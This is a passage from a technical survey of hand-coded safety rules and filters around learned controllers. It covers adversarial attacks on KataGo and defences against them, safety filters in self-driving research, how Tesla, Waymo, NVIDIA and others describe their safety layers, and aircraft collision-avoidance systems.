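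Wang and colleagues responded by hand-coding a rule into KataGo's C++ program. After KataGo has evaluated its moves, the rule sets the probability of passing to zero unless the only legal moves left are inside territory that KataGo cannot lose. It also stops KataGo from filling in that territory. An exact algorithm from 1976 identifies groups of stones that the opponent couldn't capture even with unlimited moves in a row, so the rule doesn't depend on the network's evaluations.

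The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The rule slightly weakened KataGo in ordinary play. Against KataGo without the rule, the version with it won 456 of 1,000 games when neither used search and 461 of 1,000 when both did. That is a loss of about 27 to 31 Elo points, more than ten times what Stockfish lost when its maintainers deleted the classical evaluation.

Wang and colleagues next trained a new adversary against the protected program. The adversary learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. KataGo usually did not detect the threat until about one move before the capture. This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games when the protected KataGo played without search, and 95.7 percent when KataGo examined about 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best humans.

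The rule did not cause this weakness, since the same adversary won 97.3 percent of games against the unprotected program at the same setting. But the rule did increase the computation needed for a successful attack. Training the cyclic adversary took about 109 times as much computation as training the first adversary, although part of that went into beating KataGo with search.

The rule also created a weakness. In a local standoff called a seki, whichever player moves first loses stones, so both should leave it alone. In one position that Wang and colleagues show, ordinary KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points. The protected version is not allowed to pass, so it plays into the standoff and loses by 25.5. Another adversary learned to set up such positions repeatedly, and it beat only the protected version. The engineers who wrote the rule had assumed that playing on is never worse than passing,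 which is false in a seki.

### Learned defences in Go

KataGo's developer tried to fix the cyclic weakness by starting a small share of KataGo's training games from positions in which the attack was under way. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two other learned ones. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type of network caused the weakness.

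The table shows how newly trained adversaries did against each defence, with the passing rule for comparison. More search generally makes the defender harder to beat, and searching 64 positions per move is enough to make KataGo superhuman.

| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded passing rule | Cyclic | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
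| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

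The learned defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary almost always lost once the defender searched more deeply. But every defence failed against some version of the cyclic attack, which Tseng and colleagues say a human can easily learn to avoid.

The passing rule and the practice positions both stopped the attacks they targeted, but only the rule did so permanently. After KataGo trained on the practice positions, further training raised the cyclic adversary's win rate from zero to 92 percent, using 8 percent of the computation spent on the defence. More training could not restore the passing attack, because the rule prevented KataGo from passing while the result was still open.

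A hand-coded rule against the cyclic attack would be much harder to write than a rule about passing. Passing is a single move, and KataGo's code can calculate exactly when it is harmless. A rule against the cyclic attack would have to judge whether a large ring of stones will survive the rest of the game, and KataGo has a network because nobody could write that judgement as a rule.

These win rates are a poor guide to accident rates, because road users don't normally train for months to make a particular car crash. They show how badly a learned component can perform in the worst case even when its average performance is superhuman. Ordinary testing might never reveal such failures. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness in KataGo during years of use by enthusiasts and professionals.

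### SafetyNet

In driving, the most direct comparison comes from Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, who worked at a self-driving division of Toyota. Their learned planner imitated 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. A layer of hand-coded rules then checked each path it proposed:

1. The car must be physically able to follow the path, within limits on acceleration, turning and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).
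2. The path must not run a stop sign or red light, violate another driver's right of way or leave the drivable surface.
3. The path must keep clear of the predicted positions of other road users.

If the path passes, the car follows it unchanged. Otherwise, the program generates alternative paths that keep to a lane, including an emergency stop. It discards those that fail the same checks and picks the remaining one closest to the original path.

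Vitelli and colleagues tested the planner with and without this layer in simulations based on 80 hours of other recorded drives. The figures are events per 1,000 miles.

| Event | Learned planner alone | With rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

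The planner alone had a collision about every 11 miles, and the complete system about every 217. Both rates are far too high for a real service, but they overstate crashes because coming within 5 centimetres of anything, including the edge of the road, counted as a collision. The rules also made braking smoother, but they made the car passive, so it fell behind and drove much more slowly than the human in the recording.

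The rules helped lightly trained planners most. With the rule layer on, collisions stayed close to zero even for planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving. Without it, collisions fell only slowly as training data increased.

Some collisions remained because the rules set no minimum distance from the edge of the lane and didn't fully allow for errors in predicting other cars. In one simulated failure, the learned planner drove close to the dividing line just as an oncoming car suddenly changed speed, and no alternative path left a comfortable gap. The simulation also treated the perception system's recorded output as correct, so it couldn't include a pedestrian whom the sensors had missed.

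The team then drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The rules were in control about 7.9 percent of the time, and Vitelli and colleagues don't say how much of that was necessary. At the simulated collision rate, 150 miles would produce 0.7 collisions on average, so the trip was too short to confirm the improvement.

### Safety cages and a better network

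A highway experiment shows how a filter's value depends on the learned component it checks. In *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages*, Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues trained two networks to follow a car in a single lane. The larger network had three layers of 50 neurons, and the smaller had one layer of 10. The researchers deliberately made the smaller network poor so that the filter would have errors to correct.

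Their safety cages monitor two quantities. With x the distance to the car ahead, v the following car's speed and v_rel the speed at which it is closing in, these are

time headway = x / v and time to collision = x / v_rel.

When either becomes too short, the cages set a minimum amount of braking. Commands run from −1 (full brake) to +1 (full accelerator), and the car carries out

y = min(y_network, y_cage).

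If the network outputs +0.2 and the cages require −0.5, the car brakes at −0.5. If the network is already braking at −0.8, the cages change nothing.

Each version drove for ten simulated hours. On average, the car ahead braked hard once an hour, which had never happened in the training data.

| Version | Collisions | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Small network without cages | 6 | – |
| Small network with cages | 0 | 360 |
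| Small network with cages, after retraining | 0 | 198 |
| Large network with cages | 0 | 0 |

The 360 interventions lasted 14.4 seconds in total but prevented every crash. Without them, the small network had started to brake in an emergency, then met unfamiliar inputs and accelerated into the car ahead. The larger network never triggered the cages and kept a greater minimum distance than the rule-based driver it had learned from.

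Ten hours contained only about ten emergencies, too few to show that the larger network can do without the cages. A network that crashed in one emergency out of ten would still have about a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of getting through ten without a crash. The cages also made no false interventions with the larger network, so they had no downside here. Kuutti and colleagues had tuned the cages' thresholds to avoid unnecessary braking, which is easier with one lane and one other car than on a city street.

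### Agents that come to depend on the filter

SafetyNet adds its filter to a finished planner. Engineers can also leave a filter on during training, which is useful when a robot has to learn on real hardware without breaking it. But the robot may then never experience the results of its mistakes, and so not learn to avoid them.

The effect of a safety filter depends on how it works and on what the agent learns from when the filter intervenes. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares replacement, which Simplex uses, and projection, which barrier functions use, with masking, which removes unsafe actions from the agent's choices. MuZero's legality check and KataGo's passing rule are masks. The paper also compares agents that learn, after an intervention, from the action they proposed, with or without a penalty, from the safe action that the filter substituted, or from both.

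*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the handling of unsafe actions during training can matter. It describes two methods for training agents to balance an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. In the first, whenever an agent proposed an action from which a simple fallback controller couldn't recover, a filter substituted the fallback's action. The agent learned from the substitute, and the attempt continued. In the second, the agent learned from its own bad action and a large penalty, and the fallback controller ended the attempt safely.

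The researchers trained each agent for a million steps, then tested it from 1,000 starting positions without help. Each test ended after 500 steps or at the first unrecoverable action. TRPO and DDPG are two standard learning algorithms.

| Training method | Tests with an unrecoverable action | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, filter's action substituted | 1,000 of 1,000 | 15 |
| TRPO, own action penalised | 0 of 1,000 | 500 |
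| DDPG, filter's action substituted | 1,000 of 1,000 | 15 |
| DDPG, own action penalised | 0 of 1,000 | 500 |

The agents trained on substituted actions failed every test. Their training records contained only recoverable actions, so the data had no indication that their own proposals were bad. Agents also failed every test when a random safe action, rather than the fallback's action, replaced each bad one.

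The penalty may not fully explain this striking contrast, because one method also continued after a mistake while the other stopped. Phan and colleagues also report only one training run for each combination, and results from reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, can vary widely between runs. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) tests filters in training more rigorously, using 880 separately trained agents and averaging each combination over ten random starting points.

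A safety filter can also let an agent safely wait longer between commands, because the filter catches its mistakes. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a learned controller chooses each command and how long to wait before sending the next. Long waits save communication but are risky. Training combined a safety filter with a penalty for triggering it. Disabling both shortened the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart balancing a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a simulated four-rotor drone. The cart and the drone also strayed much further from where they should have been.

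In the same experiments, the researchers also fixed the waiting time and let the network learn only the command. The filter then overrode the network on 80.6 percent of steps on the pendulum, so the system was in effect a classical controller with a neural network attached. This kind of reliance is less healthy because the system's safety record would look fine without showing whether the network could control anything.

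If a driving system learns to depend on an imperfect filter, that dependence can cancel the filter's benefit. Suppose a driver trained without a filter issues one dangerous command per 10 million km. If training with a filter made the driver a hundred times worse, it would issue one per 100,000 km. A filter that misses one in ten dangerous commands would let through one per million km, ten times as many as the driver trained without a filter issues when running unfiltered.

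A constraint is also harder to remove when a component depends on it. Engineers can delete a filter around an independently trained component and lose only the protection it gave, but a component trained inside the filter may fail almost at once without it. Engineers can test for this by turning the filter off in a simulator. Kuutti and colleagues retrained their small network on the cages' corrections and nearly halved the interventions, but they tested it only with the cages on, so it is unclear whether the 198 remaining interventions prevented crashes.

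### A learned controller that improves behind a fixed fallback

Phan and colleagues used their findings to modify Simplex, in which a verified fallback controller takes over from an unverified one. In their version, the learned controller keeps proposing actions while the fallback is in charge. The program simulates the effect of each proposed action, penalises those that would lead to an unrecoverable state, and retrains the learned controller on the results. It returns control to the learned controller once the machine is well away from danger or a simulation predicts no further danger.

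The researchers tested the design on a simulated rover crossing a field of obstacles, with a fallback controller that brakes to a stop and then turns in a safe direction. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 trips, which led to about 71,000 updates to the network. The researchers then compared the network before and after these updates by running it without the fallback from 1,000 starting points. The number of trips in which it proposed an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8, and the number in which it reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because they didn't concentrate on the situations that had caused trouble.

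As in ordinary Simplex, the safety guarantee doesn't depend on the network, so it survives the retraining. But it covers only what the fallback can prevent. In a second test, a simulated artificial pancreas gave insulin to a diabetic patient, and the fallback switched the pump off, since an excessive dose can't be removed once given. This prevents dangerously low blood sugar but not high blood sugar, which the network's reward discouraged but the guarantee didn't cover.

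### When the fallback is learned too

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need for a verified fallback as well. The main controller and the fallback can both be neural networks, and either can be wrong. At each step, the main controller proposes a command, the fallback adds commands that should keep the machine safe afterwards, and a checker simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence fails or the check takes too long, the machine continues with the last sequence that passed.

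This was tested on simulated F-16 fighters flying towards each other across a circle. The fallback consisted of neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for pairs of aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, well inside the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. When the checker enforced a limit of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while the checker let them pass 1,600 feet apart and fly much straighter routes. Fifteen aircraft came no closer than 1,500.5 feet.

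A margin of half a foot is enough only if the simulated aircraft behave exactly like real ones. The proof requires a safe sequence at the start, a correct checker and an accurate model of the machine, including the size of any disturbances. In a separate test with seven robots, Mehmood and colleagues allowed for sensor errors and disturbances by calculating every position the robots might reach, a calculation that took about 2 milliseconds. The hand-coded constraint, a minimum distance, remains in the checker even though both controllers are learned.

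Five years after Black-Box Simplex, some researchers still prefer verified fallback controllers because checking everything while the machine runs can be too slow for small onboard computers. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) do most of the calculation in advance. Their design gives a robot several certified fallback controllers and stores the conditions from which each can recover. On a real robot steered by a network that had learned from demonstrations, choosing between controllers took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

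Latent-space safety filters, which researchers have been developing in 2025 and 2026, replace the hand-written model with learned networks. One network compresses camera images into an internal, or latent, state. Another predicts how that state will change after each command, and a third estimates whether the machine can still avoid failure. Such a filter could handle hazards that are hard to describe in coordinates, such as a robot arm spilling what it carries.

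The usual proof can still apply to the predicted states, but it holds for the real machine only if the networks accurately predict those states and identify which ones count as failures. This accuracy can vary between domains, as it seems to in MuZero. In Go, MuZero could search about a hundred times longer than in training and perform no worse with its learned model than with the exact rules. In Atari games, longer searches soon stopped helping, and Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attribute this to a less accurate model. Engineers can measure how often a filter built this way fails in the situations they test, but they can't prove that a particular failure is impossible.

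## What makers of self-driving systems disclose about their rules

Companies that run learned driving systems on public roads describe their safety rules only in outline, mostly in blog posts, conference talks and release notes. Tesla deleted most of its hand-coded driving rules and put its effort into training. Waymo uses a separate layer to check every path its learned system proposes. NVIDIA's system for Mercedes-Benz runs a rule-based driving system alongside the learned one.

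### What Tesla deleted in version 12

Elon Musk said in 2023 that version 12 had almost none of version 11's 300,000 lines of C++. According to Kothari, the deleted code included instructions for roundabouts and speed bumps, which are mostly competence rules, and instructions to stop at stop signs and give cyclists room, which are safety constraints.

In its release note, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, Tesla made the narrower claim that it had upgraded the "city-streets driving stack" to a single neural network trained on millions of video clips. Highway driving still used hand-written commands until September 2024, so for much of that year a customer's car could switch from the neural network to hand-written code when it joined a highway.

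A safety rule is hard to learn from drivers who don't follow it, as stop signs showed. If only 0.5 percent of drivers stop fully, as Tesla's data suggested, then 1,000 recordings contain about five full stops, and a network that imitates the average driver will roll through. One way to make the change regulators demanded is to give full stops more weight in training. For them to count as much as all the rolling stops combined, each would need 199 times the weight of a rolling stop (0.995 / 0.005).

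Tesla's adjustment hadn't fully worked by the time of Musk's test drive. The car rolled through a stop sign and nearly ran a red light before Musk intervened. Because the system no longer had code for red lights, the driver was the last safeguard if it failed to stop.

### Limits outside Tesla's driving network

Musk's line count covers the code that drove the car, but a Tesla contains other safety software. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) cites a Tesla safety report with a separate category for manually driven cars with active safety features on. These features, such as automatic emergency braking, have to work without Full Self-Driving (FSD), so deleting FSD's driving code wouldn't delete them. But they may not be entirely hand-coded. A profile published with Elluswamy's 2025 talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* credits the end-to-end system with enabling emergency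 braking for crossing vehicles.

The steering unit has its own limits. Its electric motor can turn the wheel harder than a driver can resist, so manufacturers build these units to the strictest safety rating for car electronics. They also cap the torque that driver-assistance software may request, usually according to speed. FSD has steered by sending such requests. If it still does, the steering unit would cap the torque even if the network requested a violent swerve on a motorway, much as comma's firmware limits openpilot.

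In Europe, Tesla also has an explicit limit on speeding. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a change in November 2026 to how far drivers can let FSD exceed the speed limit. The maximum margin fell from 50 percent to 10 percent, which lowered the highest permitted speed on a 30 km/h street from 45 to 33 km/h, and the setting now returns to zero each time the car starts. Germany had asked for the cap. Human drivers don't observe a 10 percent margin, so the system can't have learned it by imitation, and someone must have specified it. But the network may receive the number as an input, in which case obeying it would still be learned behaviour.

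Even the newest American version of Tesla's software has functions that look hand-coded. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes for version 15, which Tesla began releasing in November 2026. The car can now slow down for speed cameras. If the driver cancels the slowdown twice at the same camera, the car saves the location and no longer slows down there. Ordinary program code almost certainly counts the cancellations and stores the locations, regardless of what controls the braking.

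The same notes show that Tesla kept driver monitoring but made it less strict for drivers who choose the faster driving profiles. The monitoring also now works more often when the driver wears a hat or sunglasses.

### Tesla's case against coded driving rules

Elluswamy acknowledged in the 2025 talk that separate, explicit modules had been easier to debug. He said Tesla gave them up because "codifying human values is really difficult". A car approaching an obstacle can brake early and gently or later and harder, and what passengers prefer depends on the speed and the situation. This is a good reason to learn a braking style, but it has little bearing on a safety filter's braking rule, which only determines the last moment at which the car can still stop.

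His puddle example is a stronger argument because it concerns a safety constraint. A large puddle covers the car's lane, and the car can avoid it by driving briefly on the wrong side of the road. In a February talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) explains that a rule against entering the oncoming lane then conflicts with a rule against puddles. The right choice also depends on whether another car is coming and whether the car can see far enough ahead.

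This rules out an absolute ban on the oncoming lane, but engineers can write a conditional one. Suppose that the car travels at v = 10 m/s and needs t = 4 seconds to get round the puddle, while oncoming traffic may travel at w = 20 m/s. The car needs a clear view of at least

D = (v + w)t = (10 + 20) × 4 = 120 metres.

The rule lets the network decide whether the puddle is worth avoiding if the car can see 150 metres, but forbids the manoeuvre if it can see only 90 metres. The program that applies the rule needs a reliable value for how far the car can see, but an end-to-end model doesn't have to calculate one.

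Elluswamy also shows a car on a highway losing control and sliding away from the Tesla's lane towards a barrier. FSD braked at roughly 4 m/s² before the other car hit the barrier and bounced back. A formula that considered only the other car's current direction would have reacted later. But a filter that sets a minimum amount of braking, like the safety cages that Kuutti and colleagues tested, would not have reduced this early braking. The example shows that a network can be safer than a rule, but a system can still use both.

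Timing is another of his reasons. Ordinary code with many branches can take longer in some situations than in others, whereas a neural network takes about the same time at every step. Tesla sends commands to the car 36 times a second, so each must be ready within about 28 milliseconds. Variable running time is a bigger problem for a large hand-coded planner than for a short check that compares a few numbers with thresholds.

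Elluswamy places Tesla "on the right side of the bitter lesson", and his argument is largely Sutton's, that coded modules limit how well a system can ultimately perform. He also wrote, as quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, that robots trained on human data "learn values that are aligned with what humans value". Tesla's experience with stop signs is a counterexample, at least from a regulator's point of view, because the car learned from human data to do what people do at stop signs, and regulators objected to that behavior.

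### How Tesla checks what the network has learned

Tesla's engineers can still have the network that steers the car output the positions of objects, traffic lights, signs and road boundaries, or an explanation in words. Elluswamy said that Tesla can attach these outputs during training and detach them when the car is driving. That is enough to find out why a car made a mistake, but a safety filter would need the outputs on every trip.

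In June 2026, in another talk titled *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, he gave the example of a car that tries to drive round the cones on a closed road. Engineers can check its reasoning to see whether it identified the road as closed. He presented this as a way to make guarantees about rare situations. The guarantee is weak unless something checks the reasoning while the car is moving and can override the driving command.

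The cars do have one check that works while they drive. Each car has two processors with redundant power and sensor connections, and each processor runs a copy of the networks. The copies cross-check each other, and if one processor fails, the other can drive. This protects against a broken chip, but much less against the network failing to recognise a pedestrian, because two copies of a network that receive similar images will usually make the same mistake.

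Tesla also uses a hand-coded rule against collisions in training, as TerraZero does, even if no such rule remains in its driving software. In Tesla's simulator, a neural network generates the video that the cameras would see, and the driving network responds to it. When an audience member asked whether collisions there are penalized, Elluswamy said they are, and that Tesla can detect them with a model or with "explicit collision checks". Engineers also replay old failures, such as one in which an earlier version drove too close to a person walking a dog at night. The newer version gives them more room.

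Version 15 moves further from explicit outputs. Its route planning at the start and end of a trip is now learned. Musk has said that the model has about ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, although techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View* notes that Tesla hasn't published the number. The old display drew the cars and lanes that FSD had detected, while the new one shows a realistic video that the driving network generates. According to the release notes, this replaces "all of the explicit model signals". If Tesla stops computing those signals in the car, programmers would have fewer signals to base a coded rule on.

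### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo carries passengers without a human driver to catch its mistakes. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems couldn't meet Waymo's safety bar at its scale. He pointed out that even models with trillions of parameters hallucinate, and that a car can't be refreshed like a web page when they do.

Waymo's December 2025 post describes three learned parts. A fast network combines camera, lidar and radar data to identify the objects around the car. A slower model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside lanes that are physically clear. The "World Decoder" uses both to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's path. A separate onboard layer then verifies the path using the system's structured representations.

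In August 2026 Waymo called the layer AI-based and said its techniques include reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. The stop-sign rule shows that Waymo did not simply replace its rules with a neural network.

| Part of the check | In a fully hand-coded system | In Waymo's description |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a violation | Traffic law | Traffic law |
| Where the car has to stop | Hand-coded detector or map | Learned perception and a detailed map |
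| What other cars will do | Formula | Learned prediction |
| Whether the path is acceptable | Comparison with a threshold | At least partly learned |
| What happens to a bad path | The program blocks it | The layer acts as a "hard backstop" |

Waymo has kept the constraint but replaced part of its implementation. The law still defines a bad path, and the learned driver still can't override the checking layer. A learned checker can handle conditions that are hard to write down, such as whether another driver has given way, but it doesn't allow the proofs that a coded threshold does.

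The layer adds more protection if its mistakes differ from the driver's. Waymo called the layer "independent" in August, but the December post lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the World Decoder, which also generates the path. If the layer relied only on those signals, it would also miss any pedestrian missing from the decoder's inputs. The map gives some protection because it can include a stop sign that the cameras can't see, but it won't include a pedestrian.

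A similar doubt applies to the Critic, a learned system that reviews recorded and simulated trips for unsafe, illegal or uncomfortable driving. Waymo argues that without a good Critic, the driver would risk "grading its own homework". Yet Waymo builds both the driver and the Critic by adapting the same foundation model to each task, then compressing each result into a smaller model. Training them separately will remove some shared errors, but probably not all.

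Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, gives a reason for using learned components that is close to Elluswamy's. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, he says that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for driving well. Waymo still produces a list of objects and road features for its checks. This is consistent with Dolgov's view because a rule can exclude a dangerous path with far less information than it takes to choose a good one.

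### NVIDIA's two drivers in one car

NVIDIA uses an end-to-end system for ordinary driving in the Mercedes-Benz CLA and also runs a "parallel classical safety stack". The learned system includes Alpamayo, a model that takes in video and reasons step by step about what to do. The classical stack has its own perception and planning, which NVIDIA describes as safety-certified. According to TechDefused, the company spent five to seven years developing this stack and regards its decisions as fully traceable. Like openpilot, the overall system is level 2, so the driver still has to supervise the car.

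NVIDIA keeps the classical system because nobody can completely verify the learned one. Marco Pavone, its lead researcher on autonomous vehicles, said in NVIDIA's 2025 announcement of its Halos safety programme that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification", in which engineers test each part and then reason about the whole. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, said in an interview reproduced in TechYes' *Nvidia autonomous vehicle xinzhou wu interview* that Alpamayo is very capable, but "we don't know what it can't do".

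The two systems will sometimes disagree, and NVIDIA's representatives have given different accounts of how the car chooses between them. Huang said at the CES trade show in January 2026 that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to the simpler system when confidence is low (TechInformed, 2026). RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), based on a demonstration by NVIDIA vice president Sarah Tariq, reports that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the learned system's. NVIDIA also told S&P Global that "classical safety guardrails" work with both systems, which suggests fixed limits.

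These methods can produce different results. Suppose the learned system plans to pass a cyclist with 0.8 metres to spare and the classical system plans to wait.

| Way of choosing | When the car passes the cyclist |
|---|---|
| Confidence | If the evaluator trusts the learned system in this situation |
| Combined score | If the gain in comfort outweighs the loss in safety |
| Fixed limit of 1 metre | Never |

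A combined score can favor a less safe path. If the learned path rates 0.90 for safety and 0.95 for comfort, and waiting rates 0.99 and 0.50, equal weights give averages of 0.925 and 0.745, so the car passes instead of waiting. A confidence test lets through any mistake that the learned system makes confidently. Only the fixed limit is a safety constraint in the strict sense. The evaluator may well combine all three methods, but NVIDIA hasn't published the order in which they are applied.

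The classical system also has to keep working when the learned one goes wrong, as Sha required of the simple component in Simplex. In the demonstration RoboHorizon describes, both systems ran on one chip, so their separation depended on that chip and its operating system. Counterpoint Research reports that NVIDIA plans two computers for its level 3 and level 4 cars, which would drive without constant supervision.

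NVIDIA doesn't seem to regard the rule-based driver as temporary. Soares reports in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* that the company plans to include both systems in a Mercedes S-Class intended for robotaxi services. As a carmaker, Mercedes has reason to agree. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) quotes Mercedes's chief executive, Ola Källenius, as saying that when a 4,000-pound object moves at 50 miles per hour, "sorry is not going to cut it".

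### Mobileye, Wayve and Waabi

Mobileye, whose researchers developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, has moved towards learning but kept separate modules. *AI in Tesla's FSD/Robottaxi and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"* (2025), a post on an investors' forum, quotes Mobileye's description of a "compound AI system" with end-to-end perception software. The post's writer says that some modules are now neural networks, but that Mobileye can still insert restrictions in the code that connects them. This is an outsider's interpretation, but it is consistent with the formulas Mobileye has published for such restrictions.

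The British company Wayve trains a single model for the whole driving task and is usually grouped with Tesla. But its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that developers can't just add data and hope hallucinations disappear. He wants an architecture that is both end-to-end and functionally safe. Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram of its software, but no details of how it works. Wayve has also written about an "Emergency Reflex" that it improves through simulation and could supply with data from other sensors. This safeguard is probably learned rather than coded, because Wayve describes training the reflex's internal representations.

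Axios puts Waabi in the same group, but the label reveals little about its rules. McKinsey's *Reinventing autonomous driving in the age of generative AI* finds no consensus among end-to-end developers on what such a system should look like. Some train several modules together but keep the outputs between them visible, so engineers can add checks there. Waymo's head of research, Drago Anguelov, told an interviewer that "end-to-end" describes how developers train a system, not how they divide it up. By that definition, Waymo's system is also end-to-end.

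### Safety figures and missing intervention rates

The companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate these differences. Understanding AI suspects that Tesla and Wayve play down the modules in their systems because investors like the idea of one large model. Waymo already has a validation layer, so it benefits if regulators come to expect one. NVIDIA sells carmakers the chips and software for a two-driver system and hopes to earn a share of the revenue from every autonomous mile, as its head of automotive, Xinzhou Wu, explains in The Verge's *Even Nvidia's head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026).

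Makers of self-driving systems use some terms loosely, which makes their statements harder to compare. Turing Post points out that NVIDIA publicly uses "Halos" for its whole safety programme, while an NVIDIA vice president used the word for the classical driver alone. Tesla claims in its release notes that version 15 improved the "critical intervention rate by 25x". *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* notes that Tesla hasn't defined a critical intervention or given the baseline.

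Tesla's other figures suggest that the 25-fold improvement can't refer to serious crashes. Its October 2026 safety report, which covers 12 months before version 15, gives 6,006,200 miles per major collision with FSD on and 660,164 for the average American driver, a ratio of about nine. If version 15 had 25 times fewer major collisions, the ratio would be around 230, but Tesla still cites nine in its launch video. Comparing FSD with the average driver also overstates its advantage, which falls to a factor of three against manually driven Teslas with active safety features on (2,031,221 miles per major collision). Drivers were also supervising the FSD cars, so the FSD figure measures the software and an attentive human together.

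Tesla owners have collected some intervention data. Fortune cites a tracking site on which city driving improved from 21 to 40 miles per critical intervention between versions. These figures are based on how often a person took over, so they reflect the learned system's mistakes, not what any safety filter did. The older highway figures also made the next version's improvement look more sudden than it was, because they included software from before Tesla replaced its highway code.

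Regulators see more than the public does. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says that the authority ran its own tests and checked how Tesla had collected its data. But according to EVWire, RDW can't release everything because manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information. When Reuters reported that Tesla had overstated its safety data in the application, RDW rejected the claim (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*). Outsiders don't have the full data they would need to settle the dispute.

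No company has published how often its outer envelope intervenes, or how many of those interventions were necessary. If Waymo's envelope had rejected one path per 10,000 miles, it would have done so about 20,000 times in 200 million miles. Waymo's low crash rate would be compatible with all of those rejections being necessary or none of them. Waymo could find out by running the same learned driver with the envelope switched off, as Vitelli and colleagues did with SafetyNet. It could do this safely in simulation, where it already runs tens of billions of miles.

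## Trials and deployments in aircraft, cooling plants and insulin pumps

Aviation engineers have published much of what self-driving companies keep private, including when a safety filter takes control, how its designers kept false interventions rare, and how often a learned replacement disagrees with the system it copies. Fighter jets have carried hand-coded safety filters for years, first with human pilots and since 2022 with learned controllers. To prevent collisions between aircraft, engineers have developed a table of computed answers to replace the hand-written rules, and some researchers want to compress that table into neural networks.

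### How Auto GCAS recovers an aircraft

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that it rolled level and pulled up by itself less than 3,000 feet above the ground, as the instructor was calling over the radio for the third time.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) had taken over. It works like a Simplex filter, but with a human pilot where the unverified controller would be:

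1. It uses GPS and a digital terrain map to work out what lies under and ahead of the aircraft.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery.
3. If that path would meet the terrain plus a safety buffer, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g.
4. It hands control back as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

Earlier systems only warned the pilot, which doesn't help if the pilot is unconscious. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, add that a conscious pilot may misread the warning or fly the escape manoeuvre badly.

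Pilots can interrupt a recovery, start one by hand or switch the system off, so its designers had to make a constraint that pilots would choose to keep.

### Keeping false interventions rare

The designers required the system first to do no harm, then not to interfere with the mission, and only then to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a system that harms or annoys pilots will end up switched off and unable to prevent any.

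Because of the first two requirements, Auto GCAS doesn't act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly to recover, or when a supporting subsystem fails. Without the check for subsystem failures, a faulty navigation unit could cause the system to roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground.

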